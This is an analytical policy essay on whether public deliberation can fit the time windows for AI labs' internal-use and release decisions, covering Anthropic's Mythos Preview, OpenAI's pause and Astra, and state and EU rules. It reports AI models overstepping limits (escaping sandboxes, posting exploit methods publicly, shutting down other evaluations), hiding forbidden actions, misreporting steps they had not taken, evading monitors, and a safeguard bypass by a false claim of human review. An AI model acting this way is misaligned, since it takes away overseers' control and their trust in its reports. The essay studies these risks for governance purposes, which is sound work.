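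The legislature had a narrow question, what platforms owe the public when they sell advertisements, which would also have helped. The assembly's question was broad, but the organisers had written the policy options beforehand, so participants could start weighing them at once. A company could likewise prepare options, such as different conditions for releasing a model, but it would have to write them before it knew exactly what the model could do, or lose time waiting for the test results.

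Experience is the easiest condition to reproduce. The ministry could rely on an official messaging service, a university team and software that had worked before. A company could keep a similar arrangement ready between decisions. Even so, Taiwan's organisers took at least 46 days, and a company starting from nothing would probably take longer.

The legislature was ready to act too. Governing and opposition legislators worked together on the bill in committee, according to the National Immigration Agency, and the full legislature passed it only 64 days after the cabinet approved it. A company can act without passing a law, but it may not want to follow the advice it receives. The Reuters documents indicate that Meta could have introduced full advertiser verification in any country in less than six weeks, but its policy was to do so only where the law required it. In Taiwan it complied after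 its staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit there.

Timing mattered less for this assembly than it would for one advising on a model launch. The advertisements were already running, and a rule adopted a month late would still have applied to every later one. Advice on whether to launch a model is of little use after the launch. The act also binds the platforms that show advertisements, not the developers of the models that scammers use to make them.

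The Ministry of Digital Affairs raised the developers' role separately when it met with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on 17 April, 25 days after the assembly. According to the ministry, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave preliminary agreement to submit language models to the government's AI evaluation centre.

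## Internal use of a new model at Anthropic in February 2026

Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the 24-hour review mentioned at the start, to wide internal use on 24 February 2026. It gave that date six weeks later, in the system card it published on 7 April. The problem Taiwan's legislature voted on had been public for 16 months, but outsiders had no such notice of Anthropic's decision.

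### The 24-hour review

Anthropic previously let staff use a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Staff could then connect it to agentic tools such as Claude Code, in which a model carries out long tasks by running commands on a computer. Because of the early signs in training, Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of those tools for a day.

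Only a small testing group had access during that day. Staff from the alignment, security and interpretability teams (the last studies what happens inside a model as it works) ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel. They used an automated auditor to put the model through simulated situations, replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company, and checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous skills. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. The team then wrote a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. Government bodies and other outside groups also tested the model before publication, but Anthropic doesn't list them among the review's participants.

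The reviewers found no evidence that the model was pursuing coherent goals of its own and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or cryptographic keys, even under pressure. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks undetected by a monitoring system, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out.

### What later use turned up

Anthropic calls the review a "coarse go/no-go check" on the most acute risks. The most worrying behaviour became known only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The company observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sandbox. The model did so and then, unprompted, posted details of its method on obscure public websites. In another incident, a researcher asked the model to stop one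 evaluation, and the model shut down all the similar evaluations that colleagues were running. In rare cases, early versions took actions that they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them.

Anthropic believes these versions were trying to complete the user's task by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. It adjusted the training several times and reports that the final version is much better, though not free of the problem. It judged the risk manageable, but admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them, and that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent". All of this is the company's own account. A developer has little reason to exaggerate such failures, but outsiders can't check whether the list is complete.

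The review missed the incidents partly because it was short. In a retrospective, Anthropic found that the 24-hour limit had encouraged people to look for the most blatant failures. A longer review might have missed the incidents too, because the worst behaviour was rare and arose in long sessions on networked computers, which the automated auditor imitates poorly. A small group of testers also couldn't match the variety of work that the whole staff would give the model. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the real tools.

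### Six weeks from internal use to publication

In its own tests, Anthropic found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company concluded that wide access could help attackers as well as defenders, and decided against a general release. On 7 April, 42 days after 24 February, it published the system card and announced Project Glasswing, a programme under which a limited group of organisations that maintain important software could use the model for cybersecurity only.

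A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on the day internal use began, but Anthropic states that the policy did not require it to withhold the model. The company's leaders withheld it at their own discretion, so outside advice could in principle have changed the decision.

A deliberative poll with five weeks of preparation could barely have finished within the 42 days if someone had convened it on the first day. Taiwan's assembly took at least 46 days, so a similar one would have reported after publication. The average process takes about 130 days and would have finished almost three months late. Even the fastest of these would have required Anthropic to announce the model in February.

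The public window for the earlier decision, to begin internal use, was zero, but the length of the decision window is less clear. It opened when the first signs of unusual capability appeared in training, and Anthropic's account of the release process gives no date for those signs. The window was at least as long as the 24-hour review and may have been much longer. If the signs appeared two months before 24 February, there was time for a short deliberative process, but a week would have been too short for any.

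### A decision with no outside deadline

Customers and business partners plan around the date of a public release, and California requires the developer to publish a report on the model by that date. Internal deployment has no such date because the users are employees, and the company has no launch to advertise or promises to customers to keep. The developer doesn't need a regulator's approval either, so staff can start using the model whenever their managers allow it. Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic had no separate review that could have delayed internal use.

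The lack of a deadline also means that nobody outside Anthropic forced it to decide within a day, and it could have chosen a review of a week or a month. By waiting, the company would have lost the work that staff did with the model, which it describes as very valuable, and a competitor might have gained ground. But those losses would have fallen mainly on the company, while some of the risks of going ahead fell on other people.

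### OpenAI's pause and return

OpenAI's internal use of another model is even harder to date. In about May 2026, the company announced that an unreleased model it had designed to work by itself for very long periods had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), the company had allowed limited, monitored use by staff, seen failures that its tests hadn't caught, and paused access.

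In one failure, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After about an hour, the model found a flaw in its sandbox and posted the results on GitHub.

During the pause OpenAI built new tests from these failures, trained the model to keep to its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that can interrupt a session. It then replayed some of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access "several weeks" before publishing its account in July, and saw no serious circumvention in that time.

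OpenAI gives no dates for the start of internal use or the pause, and only this rough date for the return. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how long the company took to make any of these decisions. They had known for about two months that the model existed, but learned of the pause only after it had ended.

Outside advice would have suited the decision to restore access better than the decision to pause, because a pause may have to happen within hours. Once the model was off, each extra week of waiting delayed some of OpenAI's research but added no risk from staff using the model.

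### The argument that danger begins before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* called for attention to this stage in January 2025, more than a year before either case. It argues that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before selling them, and the public is safe until the sale. But a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company.

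METR describes three ways a model could cause harm before its release. Thieves could steal the weights and use the model themselves. Employees could misuse it for ideological reasons or gain. Or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers the company doesn't control. Tests just before release come too late for all three risks if staff have already been using the model for weeks.

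METR thinks secrecy makes this worse because a developer that announces a model only on release has already exposed the public to risk without its knowledge or consent. It believes the public has a right to know what is happening so that people can prepare or give their views. METR asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, if not earlier, to forecast future models' capabilities, to protect the weights, and to disclose dangerous capabilities and their policies on internal use.

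Anthropic's review met part of the first request by testing the model's alignment before wide use. The incidents that followed are mild examples of METR's third danger. They show that a developer can test a model, approve it for staff and still be surprised by what it does, but not that a model is likely to cause a catastrophe inside a company.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, went further in a 2026 post on X, quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He added that a capable misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests. The article appeared shortly after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a safety test. According to Axios, some evaluators now want outside testing during training.

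Hobbhahn's claim is convincing for harm from a model's own actions, which can begin as soon as it can run commands, but less so for misuse by customers. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because attackers might have used it, and restricting release is still an important barrier to that kind of misuse. Apollo Research and METR both evaluate models, so they would gain work from earlier testing, but the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI support their point regardless.

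### The case for leaving the decision to the company

A company can withdraw a model from its staff much more easily than it can undo most decisions. METR accepts this, noting that the risks from internal use end when the use does. OpenAI's pause is an example. If a mistake is easy to reverse, a company has less reason to consult people for months before deciding.

But the effects of internal use may last after it stops. OpenAI quickly closed the submission its model had made on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. That leak was harmless, but a leak of a method for attacking computers might not be. Stopping internal use also doesn't prevent theft of the model, because the weights still exist. For this reason, METR considers training much less reversible than use. On that view, an assembly concerned about theft would need to deliberate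 before the training run, months before internal use begins.

Security is another reason to keep the decision inside the company. Thieves who learn that a company holds an unusually capable model know where to look, and METR concedes that secrecy gives some protection. But it argues that developers can publish how they make such decisions, and which dangerous capabilities they have found, without publishing everything about a model. The public could use that information to discuss the conditions for internal use. Judging a particular model would be harder, because it would require test results that might also help an attacker.

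The most persuasive argument is that developers need to use a model to find out how it behaves. OpenAI says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and Anthropic's experience supports this. A citizens' assembly that met before 24 February would have had the same incomplete evidence as the reviewers. The incidents happened only when staff gave the model real work, so extra months of discussion would not have uncovered them.

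This supports limited use under close monitoring, but it doesn't settle who should authorise that use. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) conclude from the 24-hour review that a check before deployment can't be the main means of control. They recommend that developers widen access in stages, monitor the model as it runs, and renew its authorisation repeatedly. The first approval would then matter less, and several others would follow. A slow public process couldn't keep up with each renewal, but it could help decide what evidence the company must have before moving to the next stage.

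### Legal duties in California, New York and the European Union

None of the three sets of rules below requires a developer to get permission before its staff use a model or to tell the public that they have started. California's law is in force, New York's has yet to take effect, and the European Union's code is voluntary.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
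| Status in October 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, for companies that sign |
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Routine reports | Summary of assessments of internal-use risk, every three months or on a schedule the developer sets | The same summary, every three months or on a schedule the office agrees to | Safety framework within five business days of its confirmation; model report before the model goes on the market |
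| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Two or five days for some serious incidents |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The framework must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally", a phrase the law doesn't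 define.

The company then sends the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The Cal OES web page for submitting these summaries, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, repeats the three-month rule. The 42 days between Anthropic's internal use and its publication would fit inside one reporting period, so the state could have learned of the model's use after the public did.

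These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. An earlier version of the bill required public disclosure of the assessments, but amendments removed that requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. METR therefore got part of what it wanted, since the public can read a company's general policy on internal use but not its assessment of the risk.

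SB 53 requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model, but only by the time they deploy it. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, except when the main purpose is development or evaluation. Giving the Glasswing partners access probably counts as deployment, but use by Anthropic's own staff does not.

The duty to report critical safety incidents does cover internal use, but it would apply to few episodes like those at Anthropic. Most categories in the definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also qualifies, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of Anthropic's incidents involved concealment, but the company rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, so it is doubtful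 that they would qualify. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing such risks if they warn the authorities about a specific and substantial danger.

New York's rules on internal use are almost the same. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a similar published framework and exempts reports on internal-use risk from public disclosure. The state has slightly more control, because a developer needs the office's agreement to report less often than every three months. The office may also share the summaries with other government bodies. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, but the statement identifies the company and its owners, not the models its staff are using. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's official statute page, *Responsible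 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use. The Act exempts some models that a company uses purely for internal processes. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. But many duties refer to placing a model on the market, and lawyers can disagree about whether they apply to a model that only its developer uses. Apollo Research has identified at least four readings of the Act that could bring internal deployment within its scope.

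The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter lists Samwald, Bengio and Schaake as working-group chairs, explains how companies can comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, running lighter tests at points they choose. One such point can be when more users get access, so a company could decide to test whenever it opens a model to its staff. Signatories must complete the full assessment before the model goes on the market. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, confirms that they must also send the AI Office their report on the model before then. It lists the deadlines for reporting incidents as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

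The AI Office receives some earlier information through each company's safety framework, which signatories must confirm at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. In the framework, the company must estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built so far. A regulator could use that estimate to prepare for a decision months ahead, and so could the organisers of a citizens' assembly if companies published it.

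The framework must also state whether, and by what process, outside input, including from governments, influences the company's decisions to develop, sell or use a model. A company may answer that it has no such process. A company that wanted to consult the public on internal deployment could describe its plan in the framework, and would have to record any later change to that plan in the framework's changelog.

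## Model releases and the days allowed for outside testing

Companies rarely disclose when their staff began using a model, but they announce releases, and some publish how long outside testers had the model beforehand. These testing periods are the best public evidence of how long a company has to decide whether to release a model. A company that gives a model to outside testers before release already knows it will have to make that decision, so it has at least the time from that day until the release to make it.

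### Testing periods since 2025

The figures for GPT-4.5 and the first two Claude models in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* and Anthropic system cards. Those for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are less certain. The newsletter writer miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, had Claude Opus 4.6 gather them from published reports and then spot-checked them. The last two rows come from METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, whose dated list of evaluations gives no access periods.

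| Model | Date of release (last two rows: METR's report) | Outside tester | Time given | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days | System card |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work; first access 4 weeks before release | Compilation |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 8 days, from 13 November | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | System card |
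| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, from 2 to 9 April | Compilation |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | METR | Not given | METR's list |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | METR | Not given | METR's list |

Apart from GPT-5, every period in the table is eight days or less. OpenAI allowed more time for some earlier models. According to miclchen, the company began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before release, and testers had versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. But METR had only six days with o1-preview that September, so the periods have not shrunk steadily. Many companies publish no figures, and miclchen warns that the available figures may not represent the industry.

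### Access time, testing time and the decision window

A tester with a week's access may spend only part of it testing. For Claude Opus 4.5, US government testers had a one-week window that included at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. Companies and testers don't always count the days in the same way. For METR's work on the o3 and o4-mini models, miclchen found that OpenAI reported 15 days and METR reported three weeks.

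Testers also tend to receive an early version. The final Claude Opus 4.5 refused harmless requests somewhat less often than the version AISI had tested, and more often remarked that it might be in a test. Anthropic, the developer, didn't think these differences would have changed AISI's finding on sabotage, but AISI had not seen the final model.

The decision window is longer than the time outsiders have to access or test a model. Anthropic and OpenAI were already testing their models for dangerous capabilities during training. A company can plan a release for months and bring in outsiders only for the last week. If outsiders had seven days of access, the decision window lasted at least seven days and may have been long enough for public deliberation.

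OpenAI was preparing outside tests of GPT-4 seven months before its release. A typical deliberative process takes about 130 days, so there was enough time for one. For most of the models in the table, the published dates don't show whether there was enough time.

The short periods limit what testers can find out. METR received GPT-4.5 a week before its release and ran what OpenAI calls "quick experiments" on the model's ability to work by itself and do AI research. OpenAI also shared some of its own results, and METR's results seemed to match them. Checking a developer's results takes less time than testing the model from scratch, and METR considers it promising. But OpenAI's system card says that outsiders who test a model only after training can give only limited assurances about its safety. They may also need to test it during development and check whether it is deliberately underperforming.

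### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in an evaluation. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial new experiments, which would have taken significant time, and declined to give a formal assessment. In a statement written with Anthropic, Apollo warned readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

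AISI did reach conclusions in its three working days. It found no attempts by the model to sabotage AI safety research. It also found that the model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5, which is hard to reconcile with Apollo's observation. The two groups used different tests, so both may be right. When AISI asked the model which of two conversations was an evaluation, the model answered correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.5. A model can evidently recognise a test without mentioning it, and AISI cautioned that this complicated its results.

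Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first got access to it. Anthropic described Apollo's work as inconclusive and said it still wanted outside testing. Its own staff were also short of time, and used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for evaluating the model. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this access to influence the tests, but didn't consider the risk significant in this case. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator thezvi thought the release was correct but wrote that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and could not be relied on for Opus 5.

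Longer access would have helped Apollo only if it had left enough time to design new experiments. A citizens' assembly would have faced a similar problem, because it would have depended on experts who did not yet have an answer.

### Testers' dependence on the companies

In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they now had much less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model, and its usage limits prevent them from running large evaluations in the time they have. Tests are also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

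Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blames much of this on companies giving access voluntarily. He told Axios that testers have to stay on a company's "good side", which makes it hard to insist on more time. These complaints come from people who want better access, and Axios gives no figures for the change, but most of the periods in the table are short enough to make the complaints credible.

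Testers can have good access even when they have little independence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. Under such terms, testers cannot warn the public that a release decision is coming.

### Official testing periods in Europe and the United States

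The EU's Code of Practice calls for much more time than most of the testers in the table had. The passage quoted by miclchen describes at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, also says that at least 20 business days are often necessary for substantially novel systems. Both documents allow for exceptions. AISI had three working days, less than a sixth of the 20.

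In the United States, President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that asks developers to give the government access to certain models before release. According to R&D World (2026), officials can have a model for at most 30 days, down from an earlier figure of 90, before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The order describes the arrangement as voluntary and uses a classified test of hacking ability to select the models.

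The European figure is a recommended minimum, whereas the American one is a maximum. The two periods also end at different points. The American 30 days end when the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, which may be weeks or months before its public release. Officials could therefore have the model for much longer than 30 days before the public does, but their formal period for examining it ahead of other outsiders would end when the partners receive it.

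The US government was already testing unreleased models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would join OpenAI and Anthropic in giving it access, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can look for dangerous skills.

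CAISI found that people could get past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, and Anthropic fixed the problem. But CAISI has no power to delay or block a release, and The Next Web notes that companies can withdraw from the agreements at any time. Companies also have commercial reasons to take part. Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that taking part makes a company look responsible and stimulates demand for security products.

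### A 130-day process beside these periods

The table below shows how a typical 130-day process would have fared if it had started on the first day of each period and had to report by the last. The final column shows the same for a deliberative poll with five weeks of preparation, the fastest format for which the OECD's data allow an estimate.

| Period | Length in days | 130-day process | 35-day deliberative poll |
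|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5: METR's access to release | 7 | 123 days late | 28 days late |
| Claude Opus 4.6: Apollo's first access to release | 12 | 118 days late | 23 days late |
| GPT-5: METR's first access to release | 28 | 102 days late | 7 days late |
| EU Code: 20 business days | 28 | 102 days late | 7 days late |
| US order: 30 days | 30 | 100 days late | 5 days late |
| Earlier US figure: 90 days | 90 | 40 days late | 55 days to spare |

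Only the 90-day period would have left enough time for public deliberation. It was long enough for the poll, a process like Taiwan's (at least 46 days), or a fast citizens' jury (ten weeks). The cut to 30 days rules out all three. Even 90 days would have been useful only if the government or the developer had told the public that testing had begun.

A process about a single model may also produce findings that are already out of date. R&D World cites a tracker in which the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. A 130-day process is shorter than the 2023 gap but more than two and a half times as long as the 2026 gap.

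If a 130-day process had convened on 13 November 2025, when AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5, it would have reported on 23 March 2026, more than six weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Recommendations about the conditions for releasing any model of that kind would still have been useful, but a verdict on Opus 4.5 would have mattered much less.

### If a developer cancels a release at the last moment

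A company could also shelve a release late, for example if internal tests 30 days before the planned date show that the model sometimes does things its users have not authorised.

In this example the decision is still open when the test results come in, a month before the planned date, but a public process could hardly use them. To report by the planned date, a 130-day process would have had to start 100 days before the results came in, so its members would have done most of their work without them. They could have recommended in advance that a developer withhold any model that exceeds its authority in tests, but only the developer's staff and testers could establish whether this model did so.

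Shelving the model, if the developer announced it, could create a better opportunity for deliberation than the original plan. If the developer still wanted to release the model, it would have to decide which improvements were sufficient, and outsiders would know that it faced this decision. A 130-day process that started on the day of the announcement would finish in time if the developer waited that long, but the developer would have no obligation to wait.

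### Reasons for short periods, and replies

Competition is probably the main reason companies hurry. R&D World reports that Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek introduced open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, within about three weeks in April 2026. DeepSeek then made a 75% discount on one of its models permanent. If a company held back a finished model for 130 days, customers might by then be able to get something similar for less.

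A common minimum of 20 business days would reduce this disadvantage, because companies bound by it would not fall behind one another by waiting. But developers outside the arrangement could still get ahead, and the American agreements are voluntary. A four-week testing period is a much smaller request than a general pause, which Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI startup Tzafon, doubts the industry could agree on. He does support voluntary agreements that let the government measure new models' risks.

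Waiting also costs money, because the developer earns nothing from a finished model until customers can use it, and long tests use expensive computing power. Developers could avoid some of this cost by letting outsiders start testing during training, which some evaluators want, according to Axios. Testers could then spend months on successive versions without delaying the release. But early versions may behave differently from the final one, so testers would still need some time at the end.

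Delay can harm people outside the company too. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected organisations, helped Mozilla fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with it, including 400 of high or critical severity. R&D World reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 critical or high-severity flaws in total. If these organisations had waited 130 days for a public process, attackers with a similar model might have found some of the flaws first.

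This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, but it doesn't justify a quick general release. Mozilla and Cloudflare benefited while the model was unavailable to the public. A developer can give a model to defenders first and take longer to decide on general release.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group and widens access later. Mythos Preview was one of several examples in April 2026. OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners. It also restricted GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, because of concerns about biological weapons and other biosecurity risks. In each case, outsiders knew the model existed while the developer still had to decide whether to widen access.

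By early May, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House had opposed the company's plan to extend access beyond the first partners, according to The Next Web. The EU wanted access for its own cyber defence, and euro-area finance ministers had discussed the risk to banks. A citizens' assembly would take longer to respond than governments, which have staff who can react within weeks, but it could also begin once the model was public knowledge.

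The first stage would have to last long enough for public deliberation. A ten-week citizens' jury would need 70 days between the announcement and the decision to widen access. A typical process would need 130 days, well over twice the current median gap between releases. A developer could give deliberation more time by announcing the model when government testing begins. Thirty days of testing followed by 100 days of limited access would then allow a 130-day process. Because the announcement would also alert thieves, the developer might have to improve its security first.

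The public has no say in who gets access first under a staged release. The developer chooses these partners, and one of them could misuse the model or lose control of it before any assembly reports. The developer can also widen access sooner than it said it would, unless it has made a binding commitment. Staging works only while the model stays on computers that the developer or its partners control. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot take back the copies people have downloaded, so any consultation on open release has to finish before the weights are published.

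## OpenAI's decision that GPT-6 Astra had reached its critical cyber threshold

Outsiders learned about Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after Anthropic gave its staff access to the model. OpenAI gave more notice with GPT-6 Astra. It published its concerns about the model's hacking ability within a day of forming them, and 27 days before releasing the model.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

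According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, tests over "the past few days" had shown significant advances in Astra's coding and cybersecurity skills. Based on these results and expert assessments, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

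| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical and pauses some internal work | 0 |
| 18 August | Many tasks remain paused; OpenAI says it will revise its framework | 11 |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | 25 |
| 3 September | Release begins, with restricted cyber features | 27 |

OpenAI took protective measures before it had confirmed Astra's capability level. On 7 August it paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools, which it required for other advanced models only during reinforcement learning and evaluations. Eleven days later, a significant number of tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and the company was moving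 safety research first.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to call the model Critical and believed its safeguards were good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the same day that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra could help with defensive tasks at launch, such as reviewing code for security, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits (working attacks). Trusted users in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity, were to get more access later.

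A deliberative poll convened on 7 August, with five weeks of preparation, would have reported ten days after the designation and eight days after the release began. A typical 130-day process begun the same day would have reported on 15 December, 103 days after the release began. OpenAI made the first decision even faster, moving from new test results to restrictions within days.

### How OpenAI makes a threshold call

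Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can independently build exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

For the Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, staff test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and give it the best available tools, to find out what a determined attacker could do with it. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's capability, since someone may later find a better way to use the model.

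The evidence for Astra included a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a browser component, into working attacks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated because the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

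Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser test, the model built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In the operating system test, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. An outside company, Irregular, tested the model too.

A separate Safeguards Report sets out how the model could still cause severe harm, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The advisory group uses it to advise whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's announcements of 7 August and 1 September give the company's conclusions but do not mention the group's advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone inside disagreed.

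*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which was responsible for such assessments. The company denies this.

OpenAI's rule is to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but on 7 August it paused only the work that fell short of its new requirements. The company could argue that "cannot rule out" is weaker than "has reached", but its *Frontier Governance Framework* says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. By that practice, the halt rule would have applied from 7 August. OpenAI could also argue that it satisfied the rule by specifying stricter controls that same day.

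OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The 2025 version gives detailed examples of safeguards only for High. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and designated Astra under the old version two weeks later. It was still working out safeguards for Critical when it had a model that might need them.

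### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination, while at OpenAI the chief executive makes it with advice from the group. Both procedures can be quick, and neither includes the public.

Anthropic had faced a similar uncertainty 15 months before Astra. On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections against theft of the model and against its use for weapons. Its policy at the time required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but applied the protections as a precaution because it could not rule it out as it had for earlier models.

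Both companies acted on doubt without waiting for proof. But Anthropic announced its precaution on the day it released the model, so the public had no time to discuss the finding before customers had access. OpenAI's announcement gave the public 27 days, which was too short to hold an assembly but long enough for outside experts to ask what evidence the company would need before going ahead.

### What the model can do and how much risk to accept

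Deciding whether Astra has reached the threshold, and what to do if it has, involves both a factual question and a value judgment. The factual question is whether Astra can break into well-protected systems. Answering it requires specialists with access to the model, and it is urgent because staff may already be using the model. The value judgment is how much risk to accept, and in return for what benefit. Citizens can have a view on that without knowing how to exploit a browser, and they could give it before anyone has trained the model.

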